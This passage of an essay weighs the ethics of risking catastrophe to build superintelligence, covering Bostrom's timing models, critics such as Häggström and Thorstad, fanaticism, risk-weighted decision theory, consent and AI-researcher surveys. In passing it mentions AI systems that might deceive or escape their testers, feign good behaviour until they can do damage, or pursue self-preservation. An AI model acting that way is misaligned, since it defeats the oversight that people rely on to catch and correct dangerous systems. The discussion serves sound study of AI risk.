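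Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, makes the best launch date earlier, because the worst-off tend to be the people with the least time left or the least to lose. He rejects the opposing view that people have had their full share of life by about seventy, which would favour the young and a later launch. In his view, people see little value in extreme old age mainly because of the frailty and loneliness that now come with it, and rejuvenation would remove those.

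Self-interest also doesn't fully explain what older people want. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake, and he expects the two preferences to roughly cancel out. That is plausible if people care only about those already alive.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The timing models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions. Before the technology exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress then, followed by diminishing returns.

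In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After it arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years, until the two fast periods end and the risk is about 20%.

If the planner could also shorten the first five years, the best choice would be to skip them and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but the benefits would come five years sooner. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then briefly delaying its deployment. The advice depends on the assumed burst. If the most dangerous moment came before the pause, because a system under test could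 already escape or deceive its testers, a rapid approach would leave people less time to prepare for it.

A pause also gives people time to learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds periodic tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, and lets the planner decide after each result. The tests are useful only if a bad result can still stop the launch. In the five-year scenario with an unknown starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years because good results allow an earlier launch.

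Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to military programmes or less scrupulous countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, although such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he estimates that any current lead is only a few months.

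### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom, who did so much to draw attention to humanity's long-term future, has now set it aside. He thinks Bostrom's stated restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause" that will let Bostrom tell critics he was only exploring one perspective, while readers take away a case for speed. Häggström also doubts that the calculation captures what existing people want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question mad and would not accept even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom's models do not rest on people's answers to such a question either.

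Häggström's other complaint is about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy has the same flaw as the plane comparison, since a patient chooses to have the operation. When Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar point in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but it leaves open whether a favourable calculation gives anyone the right to go ahead.

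Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, attacked the person-affecting view itself. Had any earlier generation adopted it, he argued, it would have staked everything on the faintest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he does not hold the view to be the whole truth. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament" of plausible theories, and thinks that governments, which spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, come closer to it than to complete impartiality between present and future people. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. (Experiments on how people judge extinction give some support to each side.)

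Another participant in the debate on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much this difference matters. In the longevity model, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, a purely self-interested person waits eight months and can expect 1,120 more years of life. If that person would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of all future generations, leaving 1,008, the wait becomes 11 years and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. This is the most damaging objection to the case for haste, because it accepts Bostrom's model and nearly all of his ethics, adding only a concern for future generations far weaker than the impersonal view requires.

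Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, as for Jones's planner, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that trade monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the 97% risk of extinction is worse, since it will probably leave nobody to have descendants.

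Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He noted that the model leaves out the distribution of the benefits and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. His reply makes clear that he isn't recommending a 97% risk, but his critic pointed out that the objection also applies to the later models, in which the planner still often launches at a risk of 20% or more.

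Other readers complained that the models, like Jones's, leave out fates worse than death, such as lasting servitude to a few people who control a superintelligence. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the break-even risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 49%.

### Is the future really so valuable?

The impersonal case for patience has critics too. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. People who make this claim tend to believe the risk is high, but he showed that a high risk, if it persists, makes the future too short to be worth very much.

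Suppose that humanity has a probability h of dying out in each century, and that each century it survives is worth v. The value of the whole future, V, is then the chance of surviving this century times the value of this century and all later ones:

V = (1 − h)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − h)/h.

If h is 20%, the future is worth four centuries of human life, no matter how many stars people could settle. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 1 − h to 1, which adds h(v + V). This equals v, so a century of perfect safety is worth exactly one century of human life, whether the risk removed is 1% or 50%. That is a great deal, but it does not far outweigh every other concern.

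The astronomical figures apply again if the present danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to believe it. A safe superintelligence is one of the main candidates for ending the danger, since it might prevent wars, pandemics and its own dangerous successors. If so, a successful launch may itself make the future long.

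Concern for future generations therefore does not always favour caution. Suppose the risk is 20% a century without superintelligence and 0.1% a century after a successful launch. By Thorstad's formula, the future is worth four centuries without superintelligence and 999 with it. If the launch had to happen now or never, the break-even risk would be 1 − 4/999, or 99.6%, which is higher than the 97% for existing people because the payoff is larger.

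### What is lost by waiting

The two views come apart once waiting is possible, because they give different answers about how fast the prize disappears. When the prize is so large that the ordinary years before a launch hardly matter, Bostrom's threshold simplifies to

p* = w/(w + k),

where w is the share of the prize's value that a year of waiting destroys and k is again the rate of safety progress. The same formula serves for either view with a different w. The table assumes a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

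| What a year of waiting destroys | Share lost per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, with a 3% discount rate | 5.5% | 34% | 3.6 years |
| Lives of existing people, without discounting | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| The long future, through a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.2% | 1.9% | 31 years |
| The long future, only through the slow loss of usable galaxies | One billionth | One in 100 million | 170 years |

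The last row uses the rate implied by *Astronomical Waste*, at which 10 million years of delay loses one percentage point of the future's value. Even at that rate, the planner does not wait millions of years, because steady progress would remove almost all of the danger within two centuries. If progress stalled while some danger remained, the wait could be far longer.

Some people argue that, on the impersonal view, AI is less worrying than other threats. An asteroid would leave nothing of value behind, but AIs that displaced humanity might have experiences and good lives, and an impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer human happiness to theirs. If such a future were worth half as much as a human one, the planner in the third row would launch at a risk of 3.7% instead of 1.9% and wait about 25 years instead of 31. The argument changes the answer drastically only if the AIs' future would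 be nearly as good as ours, and nobody yet knows whether AIs can have experiences. A good future for AIs would not benefit the people they replaced, so the person-affecting view is more protective of humanity on this point.

The person-affecting view can also favour a longer wait. If ordinary medicine cut annual mortality to one in 1,400 before the launch, existing people could wait for the benefits with less risk of dying first. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a starting risk of 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to almost 15 if the discount rate is also halved to 1.5%. Several readers objected that he should have estimated how likely such medicine is and considered cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a good way to lengthen the wait. If people could be safe both individually and collectively,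 he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

Whether future generations count therefore matters mainly because it changes how much would be lost by delaying. If people can reach a utopia only by risking catastrophe now, haste is the better choice on either view, but if they can still reach it after the safety work is done, patience is better.

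## Should an enormous payoff be allowed to decide the matter?

The calculations so far multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, so a large enough payoff can justify almost any risk. Philosophers call the extreme form of this reasoning fanaticism. It is the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, some greater good is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the modest good for certain.

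*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) considers a donor with $2,000. The donor can spend it on malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, or on speculative research, which has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives run on computers in the far future. Anyone who maximises expected value should fund the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has even worse consequences.

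### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and removes only a thousandth of the chance of winning it, so each looks too good to refuse. After 105 trades, the person has accepted a 10% chance of dying that night. After 50,000, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

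Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects, whether or not it uses expected value, must be one of three kinds. A "reckless" theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, implies that every trade is an improvement and that the last ticket is therefore better than the first. A "timid" theory implies that at least one trade is not an improvement, because a tiny loss of probability can sometimes outweigh any increase in the prize. On the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

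The most natural way to be timid is to adopt bounded utility, a scale of value with a ceiling. Near the ceiling, even a prize ten times as large adds almost nothing, so it cannot make up for a lower chance of winning. If disaster is worth 0, the status quo is worth Q and the ceiling is B, the break-even risk cannot exceed 1 − Q/B. This limit is 50% if the status quo is halfway to the ceiling, and 99% if it is a hundredth of the way there. Any ceiling blocks fanaticism, but it makes people cautious only if life now is already close to the best it could be, as it was for some of Jones's planners.

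A ceiling also has strange consequences. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to it, and this person can choose between two coin tosses. One gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The additional happy years are worth almost nothing, so the extra second of misery can make the 10^80-year toss the worse choice. If good lives anywhere count towards the ceiling, the value of ending extreme poverty on Earth also depends on how many good lives were once lived in remote galaxies.

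Timid theories can still favor long shots. If a society is nearly perfect and its records show a glorious past, total value is already near its ceiling, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. On these theories, it may then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the records are forged and the past was dreadful.

Recklessness has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. The holder would therefore rather have a new ticket than any prize they could win. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory. They also argue that reckless people must prefer the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.

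### What ancient Egypt has to do with it

Wilkinson's best-known argument for fanaticism concerns events that nobody can change. He assumes that the value of the world is the sum of all the wellbeing in it, including past wellbeing. He also assumes that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

Suppose someone denies that a one-in-a-million chance of a vast gain is better than a small gain for certain. Nobody knows exactly how good life was in ancient Egypt, so the total value of the world is uncertain whichever option this person chooses. The small gain raises the total to a given target only if the rest of the world's value falls just short of it, while the vast gain could do so however far short the rest falls. If the uncertainty about the past is wide enough, the long shot therefore has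 the better chance of reaching any given target, and the person must prefer it even though neither option affects ancient Egypt.

Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of research could resolve it. Whatever the research found, the person would again deny that the long shot was better. So they must prefer the long shot today while knowing that any possible discovery would change their mind. Bounded utility avoids this inconsistency, but only by letting the choice depend on what happened in antiquity.

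This works only if the uncertainty is enormous. In one family of probability distributions that Wilkinson uses, a one-in-a-million long shot requires uncertainty about a million times as wide as the small gain. He concedes that people may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule that out. Russell examined the Indus Valley argument and the one about remote galaxies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian version against objections from Russell and others in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney proposes a middle position called "permissivism", which allows preferences to be incomplete, so that they are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

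### How small are the probabilities in the AI gamble?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss is too close to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal bliss justifies religious belief. The gamble on AI usually involves much larger probabilities. At the 10% risk that Hubinger gave as a minimum, the same multiplication gives 800 million expected deaths, and a 10% risk is large enough to take seriously without any exotic theory.

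Supporters of AI development don't usually rely on a one-in-a-billion hope of success, so refusing to be a fanatic does very little to settle whether the risk is worth taking. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million will still find that the break-even risk of catastrophe is 90% if success is ten times as good as the status quo.

The expected value of success can still depend on a tiny probability. Suppose success would almost certainly be worth 10 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of being worth 10^12. That chance adds 1,000 to the expected value of success and raises the break-even risk from 90% to 99.9%. A person who accepts a 95% risk because of that chance is reasoning fanatically, even though 95% is not a tiny probability.

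Beckstead and Thomas point out that the obvious remedy, ignoring sufficiently unlikely outcomes, gives results that depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years looks substantial as one outcome, but if one lists every slightly different way those years could go, each may be unlikely enough to ignore. Intuition is also an unreliable guide to what to ignore. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

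### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Expected utility theory treats a certain gain of 1 and a 10% chance of 10 as equally good. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may prefer the certain gain, even when the numbers already measure everything they care about. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) describes her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, which starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use the square of the probability, so that an 80% chance gets a weight of 64% and a 30% chance gets a weight of 9%.

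In Buchak's example, someone can take a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, which is just enough to beat the dull job. With squared weights it is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10,

and the dull job is clearly better.

The AI gamble has two possible outcomes, disaster with probability p and success with probability 1 − p. Disaster is assigned a value of 0, the status quo 1 and success S. If the probability of success is squared, going ahead is better than the status quo when (1 − p)² × S > 1. If success is worth 10, squaring lowers the break-even risk of disaster from 90% to about 68%.

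| Value of success (S) | Break-even risk, ordinary weights | Break-even risk, squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

A larger prize still raises the limit on acceptable risk towards 100%, though more slowly. Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak's theory remains reckless unless utility has a ceiling, because a big enough prize can make up for any weight above zero, however small.

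This kind of caution also can't easily explain a very low tolerance for risk. Suppose that success is worth ten times the status quo and a person will accept at most a 5% risk of catastrophe. That person must then give a 95% chance of success a weight of just 0.1. If they are risk-avoidant in Buchak's sense, the weight they give a benefit falls proportionally faster than its probability, so a 50% chance can have a weight of at most 0.053. If they applied the same weights to small sums of money, they would rather have $1 for certain than toss a coin for $18, and hardly anyone is that timid. People who set such low limits for AI probably value success less highly, or have an objection to gambling with everyone's lives that a general attitude to risk doesn't capture.

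Giving more weight to bad outcomes doesn't always protect humanity, either. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people who value the far future should use a risk-sensitive theory, and that such theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. This can happen if the worst possible outcome is a long future full of suffering, since extinction would then be the safer option.

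### Gambling more than once

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a rule for gamblers to advise against betting everything. Suppose someone has $1,000 and a 75% chance of winning each double-or-nothing bet. Staking everything five times would leave them with about $7,600 on average, but with a 76% chance of having nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, they would stake half their money each time, which maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth.

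As a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out, the Kelly criterion follows from expected utility theory for someone with log utility. On that scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so applying the criterion strictly to human survival would forbid any action with the slightest chance of causing extinction. Alexander doesn't want that. He grants that even the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he thinks it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI. The Kelly criterion therefore gives no usable limit for a single gamble with extinction.

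The stronger part of his objection is that risks accumulate. Ten gambles with a 5% risk each leave about a 60% chance of survival. Keeping their total risk to 5% would require a limit of about 0.5% for each. Häggström applies the same reasoning to Aaronson's limit of 2%. If each new AI model were allowed to carry that much risk, and did, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

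These figures apply only if the risks are independent. If the danger comes from a single flaw that all the models either share or lack, ten releases may be little more dangerous than one, and every safe release is some evidence that the flaw is absent. Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the Kelly criterion, arguing that developers should take small steps and slow down when something goes wrong. That works if early failures are small and visible, but Alexander fears that a faulty AI would pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

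Repetition also weakens the common defence that maximising expected value gives better results in the long run. The philosopher Bradley Monton objected that a person lives only once. Wilkinson replied that in moral matters, the decisions of many people average out. This averaging is impossible if one of the losses kills everyone.

Repeatedly risking extinction also reduces the value of any gamble that succeeds. By the formula in Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), a future with a 5% risk of extinction every century is worth only 19 centuries like the present one. Thorstad also considers a future that keeps improving. If the second century from now is twice as good as the present, the third three times as good and so on, the total rises to 380, which is still far from astronomical.

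### When nobody knows the numbers

Uncertainty about the risk need not change the decision on a single gamble. If two equally credible experts put the risk at 2% and 40%, someone who maximises expected utility can use the average, 21%.

Uncertainty about the risk and the payoff together is harder to handle, since the most powerful technology may be both the most valuable and the most dangerous. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be a useful tool, worth 2 at a risk of 1%, or a superintelligence, worth 100 at a risk of 99%. The expected value is about 1.5, because people have only a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy the larger payoff. Multiplying the average payoff of 51 by the average survival chance of 50% would wrongly give 25.5. If the status quo is worth 1, the gamble is still better, but by a small margin.

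Extreme possibilities can also dominate a calculation of expected loss. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published a "dismal theorem" about catastrophic climate change. He argued that when people estimate the range of outcomes from limited data, the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, while the harm may grow fast. Suppose that each further tenfold fall in consumption is a fifth as likely as the last but ten times as harmful. Each then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is infinite. This would imply that society should pay almost any price to reduce the danger.

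The dismal theorem is the counterpart of fanaticism for losses, and a limit on utility blocks it too. If nothing is worse than extinction, the loss is bounded and the expected loss is finite. Weitzman accepted that such a bound was possible, but the result then depends heavily on where the bound is set. For AI, the expected gain would also be infinite if the payoff were unlimited and its probability fell off slowly too, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no answer.

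People who distrust such calculations may prefer a precautionary rule, which restricts a dangerous activity without waiting for a precise estimate of the risk. The strictest version, maximin, is to take the option whose worst case is least bad. Maximin gives no guidance if humanity might also die out without AI, because extinction is then the worst case either way.

Under Häggström's more practical rule, developers would have to show that the risk from an AI system is small before they deploy it. Others would not have to show that the risk is large, though Häggström himself puts the present risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. He compares developers with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of the physicists studied the question and judged ignition very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further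 work "highly desirable". The first test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company thought the model was probably unable to replicate itself and gather resources, and released it while acknowledging that the risks needed more research.

The main reply is that caution can also do harm. Alexander believes that research review boards, in trying to prevent a handful of deaths from unethical experiments, have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by delaying medical progress. He also blames well-meant reviews of new housing for unaffordable rents. Someone who counted only the harm from acting would have approved all of these reviews. He would be bold with technologies whose failures society can survive, as it survived leaded petrol and thalidomide, and especially cautious with those that could destroy everything. Even that caution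 may lead to deaths if AI would cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes, though a delay, unlike extinction, can be ended later.

### Who may accept the gamble?

Even if everyone knew the odds and the gamble was clearly favourable, a few people might have no right to take it on behalf of everyone else. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with a family on board. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous AI would put at risk. A larger benefit does not by itself give anyone permission to take such a risk, even though AI offers far more than five minutes.

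The best reply is that a right to refuse cannot work for risks that everyone shares. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent requires a right to opt out, which for AI would amount to the ban that Häggström concedes. Such a right might also stop much else. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. Delaying AI also affects people without their consent, including those who will die of diseases that it might have cured.

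This reply defeats an individual veto, but it does not give AI companies the authority to decide. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, so the two groups who have not consented may not have equal claims. Häggström asks for majority consent, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. Such elections would still leave out children and future generations, and no country can vote on behalf of another. A majority could also impose the risk on a minority who rejected it. But voters could at least use their own views of success, disaster and life without AI, whereas a company that goes ahead alone uses only its own.

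## What do AI researchers expect, good and bad?

The calculations in the previous sections need probabilities, and AI researchers have given theirs in several surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. They emailed everyone who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022 and whose address they could find, about 20,000 people. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of those with working addresses did.

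Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2,704 people who answered then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (2023)*, a summary by the research group that ran the survey, gives these figures.

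| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as humanity quickly coming to flourish far more | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as the extinction of humanity | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 75% because the median respondent is different for each outcome. The means for the two extreme outcomes are about twice the medians because a minority of respondents gave those outcomes very high probabilities.

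### Hope and fear in the same people

Few respondents were sure of an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome, and 64% gave some probability to both. AI Impacts concluded that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these net optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

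The most likely reason is that both depend on how powerful a person expects AI to become. Someone who thinks it will change little has no reason to expect either extreme. Some of the survey's results fit this explanation. Women, about a tenth of the sample, generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of 15%, compared with 10% among those who had thought less about it. On a separate question about extinction or a similar loss of human power, their median was also higher, at 9% compared with 5%.

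Selection may also contribute. Researchers who expect great danger and little benefit from AI have a reason to leave the field, and a survey of recent authors would miss them if they did. Those who stay despite serious fears would tend to have great hopes. Hope and fear could therefore be correlated among working researchers even if they were unrelated among everyone who had considered the career.

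Many researchers apparently expect enormous change without expecting it to make life wonderful. AI Impacts asked 298 of the respondents how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 80%, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome was only 10%.

### What changed after 2016

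In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts and its collaborators had asked researchers the same question about outcomes. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys, while the median for extremely bad ones stayed at 5%. A separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found medians of 20% and 2%, which suggests that optimism fell after that year.

The typical researcher thus went from considering a superb outcome four times as likely as a terrible one to considering it twice as likely. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. But each survey reached a different group, and the field grew quickly between surveys, so newcomers may account for some of the change.

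The median also stayed at 5% while some opinions changed. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay on one while answers shift on either side of it. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047.

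### How fast researchers would like AI to advance

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The 675 who chose one of the five speeds disagreed widely.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
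| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (38%) than slower (35%), and three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". Respondents were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so those who wanted faster progress had some reason other than worry that a rival would take the lead.

A person may want faster progress without having a high tolerance for risk. They may think that the danger is small, that AI could cure diseases people are dying of now, or that a slower pace would not make AI safer. As the timing models showed, hoping for a very large gain can even be a reason to prefer slower progress, if waiting makes disaster less likely.

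Many researchers seem to want more safety research without slower progress. If 70% would give safety research a higher priority and 65% do not want slower progress, at least 35% hold both views, though this figure is approximate because different random groups answered the two questions. Support for safety work also falls when researchers compare it with other work. Grace and colleagues described computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

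### What the probabilities leave out

None of these questions measured researchers' tolerance for risk. The survey recorded how likely they thought an extremely good outcome was, but not how good they thought it would be. One researcher may have been imagining an end to most diseases, and another a civilisation spread across the galaxies.

This omission matters because the same probabilities can justify opposite choices. Take the mean answers as the beliefs of one person, and let the status quo be worth 1 and an extremely bad outcome 0. Suppose that the other four outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 10, 2, 1 and 0.5. Building the machines then has an expected value of

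0.23 × 10 + 0.29 × 2 + 0.21 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 3.18,

which is more than three times the value of the status quo. Now suppose that life is already close to the best it could be, so that the four outcomes are worth 1.2, 1.1, 1 and 0.9. The expected value falls to 0.97, and it would be slightly better not to build them. With the other values unchanged, the decision turns on whether an extremely good outcome is worth more than about 1.34.

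A second difficulty is that the five probabilities must add up to 100%. Anyone who raises the figure for extremely good outcomes must lower another, so hope and fear will be negatively correlated even if neither influences the other. If people chose the five figures at random, favouring none, the correlation between any two would be −0.25 (on a scale from −1 to 1). A researcher who found this correlation between the two extremes could easily mistake it for evidence that hope leads people to see less danger.

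The format may also have changed the answers. Each participant received one further question, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by AI. The mean answer to its most general form was 16%, compared with 9% for extremely bad outcomes in the five-way question. The five-way question would be expected to produce the higher figure, since only it assumes that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Perhaps people give a disaster less probability when it is listed with four alternatives, or some of them count disempowerment as more bad than good rather than extremely bad.

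Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. They acknowledge that the answers don't show whether a scenario scored highly because it seemed likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

### Do the more hopeful want to go faster?

AI Impacts has released the anonymous individual answers, which could provide a partial test. Almost everyone answered the question about outcomes, and 675 people also chose a preferred speed of progress. Among researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes the same probability, one could check whether those who thought extremely good outcomes were more likely also wanted faster progress. With 675 people, even a weak correlation of about 0.1 would probably be detectable.

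Grace and colleagues report no such comparison. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and published the code, but its aim was to improve the forecasts of when AI will be able to do human work. Even a positive result would only be suggestive, because the data don't measure how good a success would be, and people who want faster progress may simply doubt that slowing down helps.

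The closest evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants chose when humanity should build it: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

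Respondents who wanted AGI sooner tended to take the risk less seriously, and this was one of the strongest correlations in the results. They tended to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Average agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" was 3.4 among those who chose "soon" and 1.8 among those who chose "never".

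In Field's sample, people who want AGI quickly mostly think there is less to fear. This counts against the idea that enthusiasts typically see a grave danger and accept it for the benefits. If they did, many people would want AGI quickly while also taking the risk very seriously, and the correlation would be weak. But the correlation doesn't show whether people want speed because they have concluded that AI is safe, or have concluded that it is safe because they want what it promises. Field did not ask how good success would be, so the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

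Field suggests a third explanation, that sceptics have not encountered the arguments. Some 63% of participants knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation. Participants who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. Field also had each participant read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the view that ignorance explains the disagreement.

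The sample has its own problems. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, 24 of the 111 participants dropped out before the final third of the survey, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the work.

### More recent expectations

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In 2025, a panel of more than 300 experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. Aaronson reported in 2026 that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had since used the company's models to prove a generalised form of that hypothesis. Answers given before that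 proof may no longer reflect what researchers hope and fear.

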